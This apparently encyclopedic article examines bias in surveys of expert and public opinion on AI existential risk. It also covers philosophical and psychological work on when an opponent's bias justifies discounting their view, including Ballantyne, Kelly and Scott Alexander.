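# Bias in surveys of opinion on AI risk, and when bias is a reason to discount an opposing view

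## What the surveys measure and what a bias argument claims

Surveys of opinion on AI risk collect people's judgments of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to do great harm. Much of the interest is in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Typical estimates range from well under 1% in one group to 25% in another. People who find an estimate implausible often attribute it to bias, saying that only worried people replied, that the question was loaded, or that the respondents' careers depended on the answer. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, observed that online debate had begun to turn tribal, with the two camps labelling each other "doomer" and "accelerationist".

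### Four groups and their numbers

In one of the earlier surveys, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They wanted to learn "what the distribution of opinions actually is", because some people feared superintelligent machines within decades and others thought the idea was science fiction. Later surveys cover four kinds of respondent and do not all produce the same kind of number.

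AI researchers have the longest survey record of any group. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each respondent gives a probability, and the headline figure is usually the median, the middle answer when all are ranked by size. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported a median of 5% in the 2023 survey for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. This means that at least half of the respondents put the chance at 5% or more, not that 5% of researchers expect extinction. The mean was higher, at 9%, because a minority gave much larger answers, which raise the mean but not the median.

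People who work on AI risk give higher figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which polled 59 attendees of a February 2026 summit on existential security, has a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave much lower figures in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. Part of the gap comes from the wording, since the summit survey also counted permanent disempowerment.

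Polls of the public usually offer categories instead of asking for a probability, so their results are shares of people. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% chose "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). This doesn't mean that the public puts the risk at 53%, and the figure can't be compared with the researchers' 5%. Other polls ask about policy and contain no estimate of danger. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of US adults held that view.

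Two surveys of the same profession can seem to contradict each other because they ask different kinds of question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, leaving the answer open, and concluded in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers were not concerned about that threat. But a researcher can consistently give extinction a 5% chance in a survey that asks for probabilities and name disinformation as the greater worry in one that asks what worries them most.

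### Three things called bias

The word "bias" covers at least three faults. A sample may fail to represent the population it came from. A question may push answers in one direction. The respondents' own beliefs may be distorted, even if the survey records them accurately. Any of these can occur without the others.

Suppose a port city plans a bridge and writes to its 1,000 harbour pilots to ask how likely a ship is to strike it within ten years. Suppose also that the best estimate anyone could make is 10%, and that half of the pilots believe 5% and half believe 15%. If all of them answer a plainly worded question, their average answer will be 10%.

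- Sample bias alone: 300 of the more worried pilots reply, but only 100 of the less worried. The average of the replies is 12.5%, although the question is fair and the pilots' collective judgment is sound.
- Question bias alone: every pilot replies, but the form has tick-boxes that begin at 15%. Pilots who believe 5% tick the lowest box they can find, and the city receives 15%.
- Respondent bias alone: every pilot replies to a plain question. The bridge, however, will bring them years of escort work, and they have talked one another into thinking a collision hardly possible. They believe 2%, they write 2%, and the city receives an accurate report of a bad estimate.

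The faults need different remedies. The city can follow up with the pilots who did not reply, and it can give different forms to randomly chosen halves of the group. Neither step helps with the complacent pilots, because the survey of them had no defect. The faults can also offset one another, so a reported 10% would not prove there were none.

Survey researchers distinguish unit non-response, where people who receive an invitation do not take the survey, from item non-response, where people who take it skip a question or leave before reaching it. Either one biases the results only when the chance of replying is correlated with the answer. If the pilots had thrown the letter away at random, 400 replies would still have averaged close to 10%. The expected error in an average is approximately the covariance between each person's chance of replying and the answer that person would give, divided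 by the average chance of replying. In the bridge case, the two halves reply at rates of 60% and 20%, and the covariance is 1 percentage point. Dividing by the average rate of 40% gives the error of 2.5 points. A low response rate therefore increases the expected error only when opinion and replying are already linked.

Non-response is one cause of selection effects, the distortions that arise when something related to the question filters the people or arguments one sees. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an example at Harvard, where people who chose to attend an event answered a question adapted from the ESPAI. Their median answer before the event fell in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. Self-selection probably accounts for much of the gap, but the organisers had also changed the wording slightly, offered bands instead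 of free numbers, and asked more than two years later.

Selection can occur long before a survey is sent out, because people's views on AI can affect which field they enter. A person who thinks advanced AI is centuries away has little reason to take a job in AI safety, and a person who thinks AI research will end in disaster has a reason to stay out of it. Even if everyone in one of these professions responded to a survey, the results would accurately represent that profession but not all informed people.

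Question bias is harder to see from a single result. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five differently worded national polls from 2026 and found that the share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. The polls also differed in date and method, so the spread cannot all be attributed to wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, as arguing that the ESPAI's request for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Dietterich was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. If many researchers declined for the same reason, the questions would have biased the sample.

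### From a biased respondent to a bias argument

People form mistaken beliefs for many reasons, including unfamiliarity with small probabilities. The reason that comes up most in disputes over AI is motivated reasoning, the mostly unconscious tendency to reach conclusions that are comfortable or useful to the reasoner. It differs from lying because the reasoner believes the conclusion, as the pilots who wrote 2% did.

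A bias argument concludes from such a suspicion that a view should count for less because people hold it out of bias. The term comes from *Caution On Bias Arguments*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex. Anyone who makes the argument has to show that a motive exists, that it shaped the belief, and that it made the belief less reliable. A pilot with a stake in the bridge may have ignored that stake or reached the right estimate anyway.

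Alexander's main worry is that possible biases are too easy to find. In his example of colonising the moon, science fiction and lobbying by aerospace firms could bias people in favour, while a dislike of technology or a fondness for green landscapes could bias them against. Similarly, a researcher who plays down AI risk may be protecting a career in AI, and an advocate who plays it up may be protecting a career in AI safety. Alexander also points out that the party with the most at stake is often the best informed, and admits that he has no clear principle for deciding which consideration should carry more weight. This difficulty applies to AI researchers, whose work gives them both their knowledge and their stake.

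Bias arguments are easily confused with criticism of a survey's method. If worried researchers replied to a survey more often than others, the published median misstates what researchers think, but that is no evidence that the worried researchers' judgment is biased. Showing that a sample was representative also doesn't rule out a bias shared by the whole profession.

### Opinion and risk

Even a survey without these faults would measure what people believe about the risk, not the risk itself. The pilots might reason honestly from everything they know and still be wrong because shipowners are about to order much larger vessels.

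Mathematics provides a real example. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the preprint on the 2023 ESPAI, reported that researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by around 2050. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs by the next day.

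A forecast of this form leaves half of the probability for earlier dates, so one early arrival does not show that it was unreasonable. Still, three years instead of 27 is a large error, and a larger sample would only have given a more precise estimate of what researchers expected in 2023. The error about mathematics can't be applied directly to researchers' estimates of extinction risk, which may be too high, too low or about right, because that risk depends on much besides the speed of progress.

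Estimates of extinction can't be checked this way either. If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, that will be consistent with both a 5% and a 0.38% risk. The individual answers differ so widely that many must be badly wrong, though combining them might produce an estimate more accurate than most of them. The survey teams acknowledge these limits. Grace and colleagues warn against treating experts' predictions as a reliable guide to objective truth, and the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation valued the answers it collected as a record of how researchers perceive risk rather than for their predictive power.

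### Why ask researchers at all

Katja Grace, who has led the ESPAI since 2016, answered this objection in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. People have often assumed or said that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. Grace argues that the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured if this were true, and that asking researchers is the way to find out whether it is.

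Even a poor sample can show that a substantial number of researchers see a real danger. In 2023, AI Impacts contacted around 20,000 researchers and about 2,700 responded. Of those, 58%, or nearly 1,600 people, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the worst case, where every non-respondent would have put the chance at zero, those 1,600 would still be about 8% of the researchers contacted, but the median would fall from 5% to zero. This calculation doesn't address Dietterich's complaint, because a loaded question could inflate the answers of everyone who replied.

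Evidence from outside the ESPAI has since made it very hard to maintain that nobody is worried. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned of a real risk that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, though their signatures do not show what share of their colleagues agree. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers questioned in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. How many people are worried, and how much, remains open, and bias in the sample or the survey's questions matters a great deal to the answer.

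Grace's other reason concerns policy. A government that speeds up a technology or regulates it carefully is already relying on some view of the benefits and harms, even if nobody has written that view down. Grace argues that where no trustworthy quantitative model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is deciding. She would rather see the estimates prompt urgent, dedicated analysis than have anyone act on the exact figures.

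This is a good argument for surveying some informed group, but a weaker one for preferring AI researchers to forecasters or anyone else who is informed. It also depends on pooled guesses being accurate. Pooling cancels errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't remove an error that most respondents share, which is what critics allege when they call a whole profession biased.

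## When an opponent's bias is evidence: the philosophical analysis

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can give the figure alone or give reasons for it. The figure alone is testimony, and anyone who accepts it is relying on the researcher's knowledge and judgment, so evidence that the researcher is biased is a reason to trust it less. If the researcher gives reasons, they form an argument, and a listener who can check every step doesn't need to rely on the person who made it. Much of the philosophical criticism of bias arguments starts from this difference between testimony and argument.

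### Testimony and argument

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as settling whether the belief is true. The origin still matters when people have little other evidence. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. If the dream had been the only evidence, its unreliability would have been a good reason to doubt the structure. But chemists later tested the structure in the laboratory, and their results don't depend on how Kekulé got the idea.

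C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, named a version of the fallacy in his 1940s essay "Bulverism". The name comes from an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so only because he is a man. The boy concludes that instead of refuting an opponent, one can assume the opponent is wrong and explain the error. Lewis had in mind followers of Freud and Marx, who traced other people's beliefs to psychological complexes or class interests, and he pointed out that others could explain away their beliefs in the same way.

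Lewis also gave the more ordinary example of a man who works through his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. Other people have to do the sum themselves to find out whether this is wishful thinking; studying his psychology won't tell them. If the sum is right, his wishes are irrelevant, and if it is wrong, they may explain the mistake. The example works because other people can see the accounts. If the man had burned them, his word would be the only evidence, and his wish to be rich would matter a good deal.

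Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, made a related point in his 2007 essay "Argument Screens Off Authority". If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent make equally surprising statements about rocks without explaining them, a listener is right to believe the geologist far more readily. This changes when the speakers give their full arguments. The truth of a claim affects how good the arguments for it are, which in turn affects what experts believe, so a listener who knows how good the argument is learns nothing more about the claim by hearing which experts accept it. In symbols, P(claim | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim | argument), and statisticians say that the argument "screens off" the belief. The expert's bias is then irrelevant too, because it affects only how the expert responds to the argument.

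Yudkowsky accepted that the screening is seldom complete in practice. Few listeners can judge every step of a technical argument, and an expert may know of counter-evidence the listener has not seen.

An argument can also mislead when every statement in it is true, because the speaker chose which facts to include. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, discusses this kind of selection as a form of bias, according to a review of his book in Public Discourse (2023). The harbour pilots in the bridge example could send the city a list of a hundred safe passages and leave out the near misses. Checking the list would turn up no errors. The city should accept the passages on the list but ask what was left out, because it knows the pilots want the bridge.

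Someone can select speakers in the same way. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that a juror may discount an expert chosen by a lawyer, even with no reason to think the expert is psychologically biased, because the lawyer was always going to find someone who agreed.

### How far testimony should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and then a witness asserts it. How far the listener should move depends on how likely the witness would be to assert the claim if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Say these probabilities are 90% and 30%. Out of 100 such claims, 10 are true and 90 are false. The witness asserts 9 of the true ones and 27 of the false ones. So 9 of the 36 claims the witness asserts are true, and the listener should move to 25%.

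A bias in favour of the claim makes the witness more likely to assert it when it is false.

| Witness | Chance of asserting the claim if true | Chance of asserting it if false | Probability of the claim after the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Biased | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 14% |
| Would say it regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |

Multiplying odds gives the same results. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The fairly reliable witness is three times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false, so the odds become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. For the witness in the last row, the multiplier is one, so the assertion carries no information and the listener goes back to 10%.

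The listener doesn't go below 10%. Philosophers call this kind of reason for doubt undercutting, because it removes the support that some evidence seemed to give without supporting the opposite conclusion. The arithmetic therefore doesn't support concluding that AI is safe just because AI safety researchers have a stake in alarm, or that AI is dangerous just because AI companies have a stake in reassurance.

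Usually the listener only suspects a bias. If the witness is equally likely to be fairly reliable or to say the same thing regardless of the truth, the chance that the witness would make the claim if it were false is 0.6, halfway between 0.3 and 0.9. The listener should then give the claim a probability of about 14%. A suspicion of bias therefore justifies a partial discount, whose size depends on how good the grounds for the suspicion are.

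Biased testimony can count against a claim if the witness would be more likely to give it when the claim is false. Suppose that a manufacturer with good safety data usually publishes them, and that a manufacturer without such data offers only assurances. The chance that customers hear only an assurance might be 0.2 if the product is safe and 0.9 if it is not. Hearing only an assurance would then lower the probability that the product is safe from 10% to about 2%. The probability falls because the data are missing, and a company with money and a motive to supply them would have done so if it could. This reasoning applies to an AI company's assurances only where the company could have produced better evidence, and it is doubtful that anyone could produce such evidence on the risk of human extinction.

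Learning of a witness's bias can also lower a listener's confidence just because the listener had already counted the testimony. Someone who went from 10% to 25% after hearing the witness, then learned that the witness would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, should return to 10%. The 15-point drop cancels the earlier rise and is not evidence that the claim is false.

Testimony is stronger evidence when it goes against the witness's known bias. A witness with a stake in denying a claim might have a 50% chance of asserting it if it were true and only a 5% chance if it were false. The witness's assertion would then raise the probability of the claim from 10% to 53%. By this reasoning, the 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed a 2026 warning that AI development could outrun human control are especially valuable witnesses, provided they had no other strong motive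 to sign.

Because a survey combines testimony from many people, it matters whether they share a bias. Five witnesses like the one in the table's middle row, each judging independently, would together raise a probability of 10% to 46%. If four of them just repeat what the fifth told them, the five count as one witness and raise it to 14%.

### What a debunker has to know

All of this requires an estimate of how biased the witness is. Ballantyne, then a philosopher at Fordham University, examined what could entitle anyone to make one. He uses "debunking" to mean rejecting someone's testimony by attributing a bias to them. In one of his examples, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick discussed politics patiently and at length but never agreed. Putnam decided that Nozick's emotions and judgments kept him from a certain kind of sensitivity about politics, and Putnam did not change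 his own views.

Debunking matters most between what philosophers call epistemic peers, people who are about equally informed and equally able to answer a question. Conciliationists hold that learning that a peer disagrees is always a reason to become less confident, and their opponents hold that sometimes it isn't. Both camps accept that good evidence of bias can show that the other person was not a peer on the question. Someone with such evidence can keep more of their original confidence.

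The reasoning goes from the premise that someone is biased about a question to the conclusion that their report on it deserves less confidence. Ballantyne thinks this step is fairly easy to justify. A bias is a tendency to form inaccurate or unreasonable views, so it makes a person less reliable to some degree, though they may still be right. The premise is harder to justify, and he considers four ways to do it.

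Ballantyne calls the least defensible of them dogmatic dismissal. The debunker reasons that his view is correct, so his opponent's must be mistaken. Since the opponent has the same evidence and abilities and hasn't made a mere slip, the debunker concludes that the cause must be bias. Anyone could use this reasoning against any opponent, including one they recognise as better informed, and would never have to change their mind. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, rules it out with a general requirement that people judge an opponent's credentials independently of the reasoning that led them to their own side of the dispute.

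Sometimes the evidence is so overwhelming that refusing to accept it is a sign of bias. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen's example is the Flat Earth Society, some of whose members are clever and know about the photographs from space. Ballantyne agrees that we can infer bias from someone's rejection of the evidence in such cases, but thinks they are rare among the disagreements people care about. The probability of extinction from AI is clearly not such a case, because no available evidence compels every reasonable person to answer 0.38%, 5% or 25%.

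In the strategy that Ballantyne calls self-exculpating, the debunker starts from the belief that he is unbiased and concludes that if one side must be biased, it is the other. The philosopher Richard Fumerton has defended a similar strategy, saying that he thinks he has more self-knowledge than many of his colleagues. Ballantyne replies that most people would think the same of themselves. Psychologists have found that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot, and that introspection is a poor way to detect one's own biases.

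Ballantyne compares the debunker to a pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet. The pilot knows that lack of oxygen impairs judgment at that height and that affected pilots feel clear-headed. Her calculation of the remaining fuel looks right to her, but rechecking it won't help much, because the same impairment would affect the second check. She needs something like an oxygen detector, which works regardless of the state of her brain. Similarly, a debunker who has learned about the blind spot needs some reason to trust himself that doesn't come from introspection. Ballantyne considers techniques for reducing one's own bias, such as arguing against one's first judgment. He concludes that few people have good reason to think they have used them successfully, partly because the techniques can backfire.

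The most promising strategy is to identify a specific biasing factor. In Christensen's example, a listener at a school music contest thinks Kirsten played much better than Aksel, but the man in the next seat says the opposite. He turns out to be Aksel's father. The listener can discount the father's opinion without assuming that Kirsten played better, so the strategy meets the independence requirement. Ballantyne adds that if the father is also a professional judge of such contests, with special training in avoiding favouritism, the listener can no longer discount his opinion just because he is Aksel's father.

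A debunker who uses this strategy has to know several things about the other person:

- The factor really does distort judgments of this kind. People rely on rough theories about what biases others, and those theories sometimes overstate the effect of self-interest.
- The factor affected this person's judgment. Observers tend to explain behaviour by character and to overlook the situation the person was in.
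- Nothing counteracted it, as the father's training did, and the debunker has made a proper search for such things. A debunker who never looks will never find any.

He also has to know that the factor doesn't apply to him. If it does, he has discredited himself along with his opponent.

A critic who dismisses an AI researcher's low estimate of extinction risk because the researcher's career depends on AI would need evidence that careers in AI lower people's estimates. The critic would also have to consider whether the researcher's detailed knowledge of the systems, or a history of publishing unwelcome results, made up for any such bias, and whether the critic's own income or standing depends on the risk being high. Someone who dismisses a safety researcher's high estimate would have to make the same checks, this time for a career that raises estimates and for their own interest in the risk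 being low.

Ballantyne thinks debunking is sometimes reasonable, as when the listener at the music contest discounts Aksel's father, or the public discounts climate scientists paid by the oil industry. But he concludes that in harder cases, once people know how unreliable judgments about bias are, they will often lack good reason to debunk, and so should hold their controversial opinions less confidently.

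A listener can give a suspected bias some weight before establishing it, so this standard may seem too strict. In the earlier example, a 30% chance that the witness would have said the same thing regardless lowers the result from 25% to 17%. But a listener who discounts opponents on a suspicion that weak must also apply the same standard to people who share the listener's view, and to the listener's own judgment. Doing so would usually lower confidence on both sides, which is close to what Ballantyne recommends.

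Ballantyne also calls for more principled ways of judging bias and takes recusal as a model. Journal editors and college deans step aside from decisions in which they have an interest, whether or not they feel biased. He admits he isn't sure how to extend the practice to belief in general.

### Why opponents look biased

Debunking is hard to justify, yet people do it readily. Part of the reason is psychological, but Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, finds another part in the concept of bias itself. In his account, bias typically involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. For example, a court that occasionally convicts an innocent person because of faulty evidence has made mistakes, but it is biased if the mistakes happen because the judge thinks that members of one racial group are probably guilty.

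Someone who applies this definition has to use their own view of what is correct. Suppose a woman who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 20% meets a group of forecasters whose answers are lower than hers on extinction, loss of control and several related questions. From her point of view, they depart from the truth repeatedly and in the same direction, which is what Kelly's definition requires. From theirs, she departs from it in the opposite direction. Neither side needs to know anything about the other's careers or psychology to reach this conclusion. Kelly argues that people are often rationally required to think their opponents biased in this way.

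Public Discourse reports his comparison with a devout student who believes his religion's doctrines but won't say that followers of other religions are mistaken. The student's position is unstable, because believing a doctrine commits him to thinking that people who deny it are wrong. A single disagreement commits a person only to thinking that the other has made a mistake, and the charge of bias arises when the mistakes seem to form a pattern.

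In a later article, *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, Kelly uses the same account to explain why an accusation of bias so often provokes a counter-accusation. The accused thinks the original judgment was accurate, so the accuser seems to be the one with a distorted view. Kelly also argues that introspection must be an unreliable way to find one's own biases, and that this isn't a quirk of human psychology. People who check whether their beliefs are true have to rely on those same beliefs, so the beliefs will seem true.

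If Kelly is right, much of what the two sides say about each other's bias follows from what they already believe about AI. Their accusations are then sincere, and perhaps even rational, but they give neither side additional support. Someone who thinks the forecasters are biased because she finds their numbers too low can't then cite that bias as a reason to ignore the numbers. She would be counting her own opinion twice, as in the dogmatic dismissal that Ballantyne rejects.

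Kelly does give the unbiased side an advantage. According to *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Matheson's critical examination of Kelly's position, Kelly thinks a person who is in fact unbiased may rely on that fact to conclude that the opponent is biased. Kelly defends this partly on the ground that some question-begging reasoning is permissible. He also speculates that the advantage grows over time, because people with accurate views on a subject will tend to choose good sources and improve their views further, and people with distorted views will tend to trust the wrong sources.

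A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* questions whether this advantage is rational. The reviewer imagines a man who has a reliable inner compass but no evidence of it. When blindfolded and spun around, he points north ten times out of ten. He is more reliable than someone guessing, but the reviewer thinks he has no better reason for his belief. Someone who happens to be free of bias but can't show it is in a similar position. The advantage Kelly describes is of no use to a third party choosing between two groups of experts, because the third party would first have to know which group has it.

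The reviewer also objects to the definition. A basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and misapplies it equally to both teams departs systematically from what is correct, but he is incompetent, not biased. People who once believed that the sun goes round the earth weren't biased either, because they were following misleading evidence. Kelly anticipates such cases and replies that he wants to capture the most important notion in the area, even if his account differs from ordinary usage at the margins. The objection is important for surveys of AI risk. The 2023 respondents who expected AI to take decades to solve famous mathematical problems all erred in the same direction, giving dates that were far too late. They may still have been unbiased in the usual sense, if they reasoned sensibly from evidence that turned out to be a poor guide.

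### Alexander's objections and exceptions

In his Slate Star Codex essay, Scott Alexander makes four objections to bias arguments in ordinary debate, one of which is that possible biases are too easy to find. He also allows several exceptions.

Alexander applies that complaint to himself. He belongs to some groups that lean conservative and others that lean liberal, so critics from either party could explain away whatever he says. Some of the biases people name hardly explain anything. For example, saying that "anti-tech populism" drives support for regulating technology companies may only restate that people support regulating them.

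This complaint can be stated precisely in terms of probability. Evidence should change a listener's mind only if it was more likely to appear under one hypothesis than the other. If a critic could have told an equally persuasive story about motives whether or not the witness was biased, the story shouldn't change the listener's estimate of the bias.

Alexander's second objection is that people notice the biases that work against their side and regard those that favour it as unimportant. An enthusiast for technology will see hostility to technology everywhere and doubt that enthusiasm distorts anyone's judgment. Because there are many possible biases to choose from, people can find ones that suit them.

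His third objection is that no clear principle settles whether to trust the party with more at stake. The objection is strongest in his example of King Edward and a Jew debating whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew has far more to lose, and it would be appalling to discount his opinion for that reason. Kelly observes that bias depends on a person's role, which makes some of these cases easier. He imagines a woman who saw a crime and is therefore convinced that the defendant is guilty. She would be a biased judge at the trial, but nothing disqualifies her as a witness. AI researchers could likewise be valuable witnesses to how their systems behave and still be the wrong people to decide whether their own field should slow down.

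The last objection is that a bias argument gives the accused person no clear way to respond. A straight man already knows that he is one. When somebody tells Alexander that his background may have shaped an opinion, he reconsiders it and it still seems right. He can't tell whether he should abandon it, keep it and feel guilty, or accuse the other person in return. Alexander accepts that strong enough circumstantial evidence about how a belief arose can justify doubting it even when it seems convincing. He thinks that learning of one more possible bias is rarely evidence that strong, particularly for people who have already allowed for their own biases.

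Bias arguments can also do practical harm. Accused people become defensive and find it harder to change their minds, because doing so would look like admitting that the accusation was true. The accuser usually gains nothing in exchange. Anyone who thinks the other side is more biased presumably also thinks their own side has better evidence, and could have talked about that evidence instead. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each side is sure that the other is the biased one and is tempted to say so, but both are worse off when both do, because they then argue about who is biased instead of the question they disagreed on.

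These objections apply with most force to vague accusations between strangers. Alexander's exceptions describe cases where an accusation contains more information.

He thinks it is fair to mention a bias that will surprise the listener. His example is a study showing that a drug works, run by the company that makes the drug. A listener who had assumed the study was independent now has a reason to reconsider the result.

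It is also fair to mention a bias that someone has measured. If 90% of social scientists were registered Democrats, or a known share said they felt uncomfortable expressing conservative views at work, there would be data to discuss and not just competing stories. But such figures don't measure how much the bias distorts anyone's conclusions. The share of survey respondents who work for AI companies would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show whether their employment had lowered their estimates of risk by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

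His next exception is for cases with a less biased alternative. A reader who distrusts a drug company's trials can look for trials by independent laboratories, but a reader told to distrust economists because they all favour capitalism has nobody else to ask. Surveys of AI risk fall between these cases. Superforecasters have no careers in AI to protect, but they know less about AI than the researchers do, so preferring them means giving up expertise for a supposed gain in neutrality.

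Alexander exempts private conversations between people who trust each other, since he would take a possible bias seriously if a well-meaning and intelligent friend raised it. He thinks the idea of bias is most valuable when people use it to look for their own biases. People know more about their own history than strangers do, and they are less likely to invent charges against themselves. They can also act on what they find. Alexander suspects that he is biased against communism because many of the communists he met were unpleasant to him, so he looks for good communist books and arguments. Ballantyne would warn that honest introspection can miss a bias completely and leave a person more confident than before.

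### When nobody can check the argument

The advice to discuss the evidence and leave motives alone is easiest to follow for people who can assess the evidence. Most readers of a survey on AI risk can't, and the survey reports a median of 5% without an argument they could assess. How much weight the figure deserves therefore depends on the respondents' authority and bias. A reader who changes their opinion at all because of the figure has implicitly assumed something about how likely researchers would be to give that answer if the risk were much lower or much higher. A reader who refuses to think about motives still makes such an assumption, usually that the respondents are unbiased.

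Some experts also have arguments that they won't publish. A researcher might believe that AI is close to some dangerous ability because two existing techniques would work well together, but withhold the details so that nobody combines them. Outsiders can't examine the argument, so they have to decide how far to trust the researcher, and they should consider what the researcher stands to gain.

A defender of bias arguments might compare them to prosecutions. Judges hear prosecutors even though a clever lawyer could make a case against anybody, because some cases are stronger than others and a trial can reveal which. This is a good reply to anyone who would ban bias arguments altogether, but it doesn't justify the way people usually make them. Courts also hear the defence, whereas someone who looks for motives to exaggerate the risk from AI, and never for motives to play it down, has considered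 only one side.

Suppose the listener who starts at 10% is now considering the claim that some technology is dangerous. One group of experts asserts the claim, and is three times as likely to do so if it is true as if it is false. Another group denies it, and is three times as likely to do so if it is false as if it is true. If the groups judged independently, their testimony cancels out and the listener stays at 10%.

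The probability changes if the listener applies a bias argument to only one group. If the listener decides that the experts who deny the danger would have denied it whether or not it was real, only the worried experts count, and the probability rises to 25%. If the listener decides instead that the worried experts would have raised the alarm regardless, the probability falls to just under 4%. The experts have said the same things in both cases. A listener who discounts both groups equally stays at 10%, however large the discount.

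So a reader who can't check the arguments should consider both sides' motives and look for evidence that would have been different without bias. Alexander's suggestion of asking people what they feel uncomfortable saying could work for AI researchers, particularly if the survey were anonymous and asked about pressure in both directions. Comparing people with similar knowledge but different stakes would also help, such as researchers who have left AI companies and those who have stayed, although researchers' opinions may also affect whether they leave.

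A correct account of people's motives can still leave open whether their claims are true. In 2019, critics of forecasts that very capable AI would arrive soon pointed out that such forecasts attracted money and attention. The incentives were real, but the enthusiasts were still right that most people underrated how far AI would advance in the next few years. Someone who ignored their forecasts because of these incentives would have had to rely on other evidence about AI progress. Treating the hype as a sign that progress would be slow would have been a worse mistake, because the incentives to promise rapid progress were not evidence that it wouldn't happen.

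## Experiments on motivated reasoning and on seeing bias in others

Anyone who accuses an opponent of bias assumes that motives distort beliefs and that people can recognise bias in others. Psychologists have tested both assumptions, mostly with students and online volunteers, and mostly on questions of party politics.

### Judging other people's bias

In the 1980s the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were slanted against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were slanted in its favour. The groups even disagreed about what the reports contained, with pro-Israeli students saying that 57% of the references to Israel were unfavourable and pro-Arab students saying 26%. Psychologists call this the hostile media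 effect.

The groups couldn't both be right about the direction of the slant, but they had no agreed standard of neutral coverage, so the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Kelly's account of bias predicts this result, since each group compared the reports with its own view of what had happened. A reader who finds a survey on AI risk slanted may likewise be comparing it with their own view of the risk.

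Some biases that people suspect in their opponents are weak when psychologists measure them. In *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, Reins and Wiegmann reported two experiments with 1,040 people. They asked partisans whether political figures who had spread misleading information were lying, and how much they expected party loyalty to affect other people's answers. Participants' own judgments depended only weakly on whether the figure belonged to their party.

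Emily Pronin and colleagues first demonstrated the bias blind spot in 2002. They described various biases to people, who said they were less prone to these biases than others were. A preregistered replication in 2021 found the same. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested possible causes in two experiments with 1,057 people. In the larger experiment, 653 Americans and Canadians each read about seven biases and rated themselves and "the average survey respondent" on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the average respondent 4.73 and themselves 4.20, a gap of a little under half a standard deviation.

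If everyone in the sample had answered accurately, the two averages would have been about the same, because the participants were the survey respondents. The gap shows that people made errors, but not whether they thought too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. Mandel and colleagues found most support for a less interesting explanation of the blind spot. The descriptions told participants that people in general have these biases, and participants could have accepted this about the average person without seeing a reason to apply it to themselves. In line with this, 74% of participants rated others above the middle of the scale on average, while only 50% rated themselves above it.

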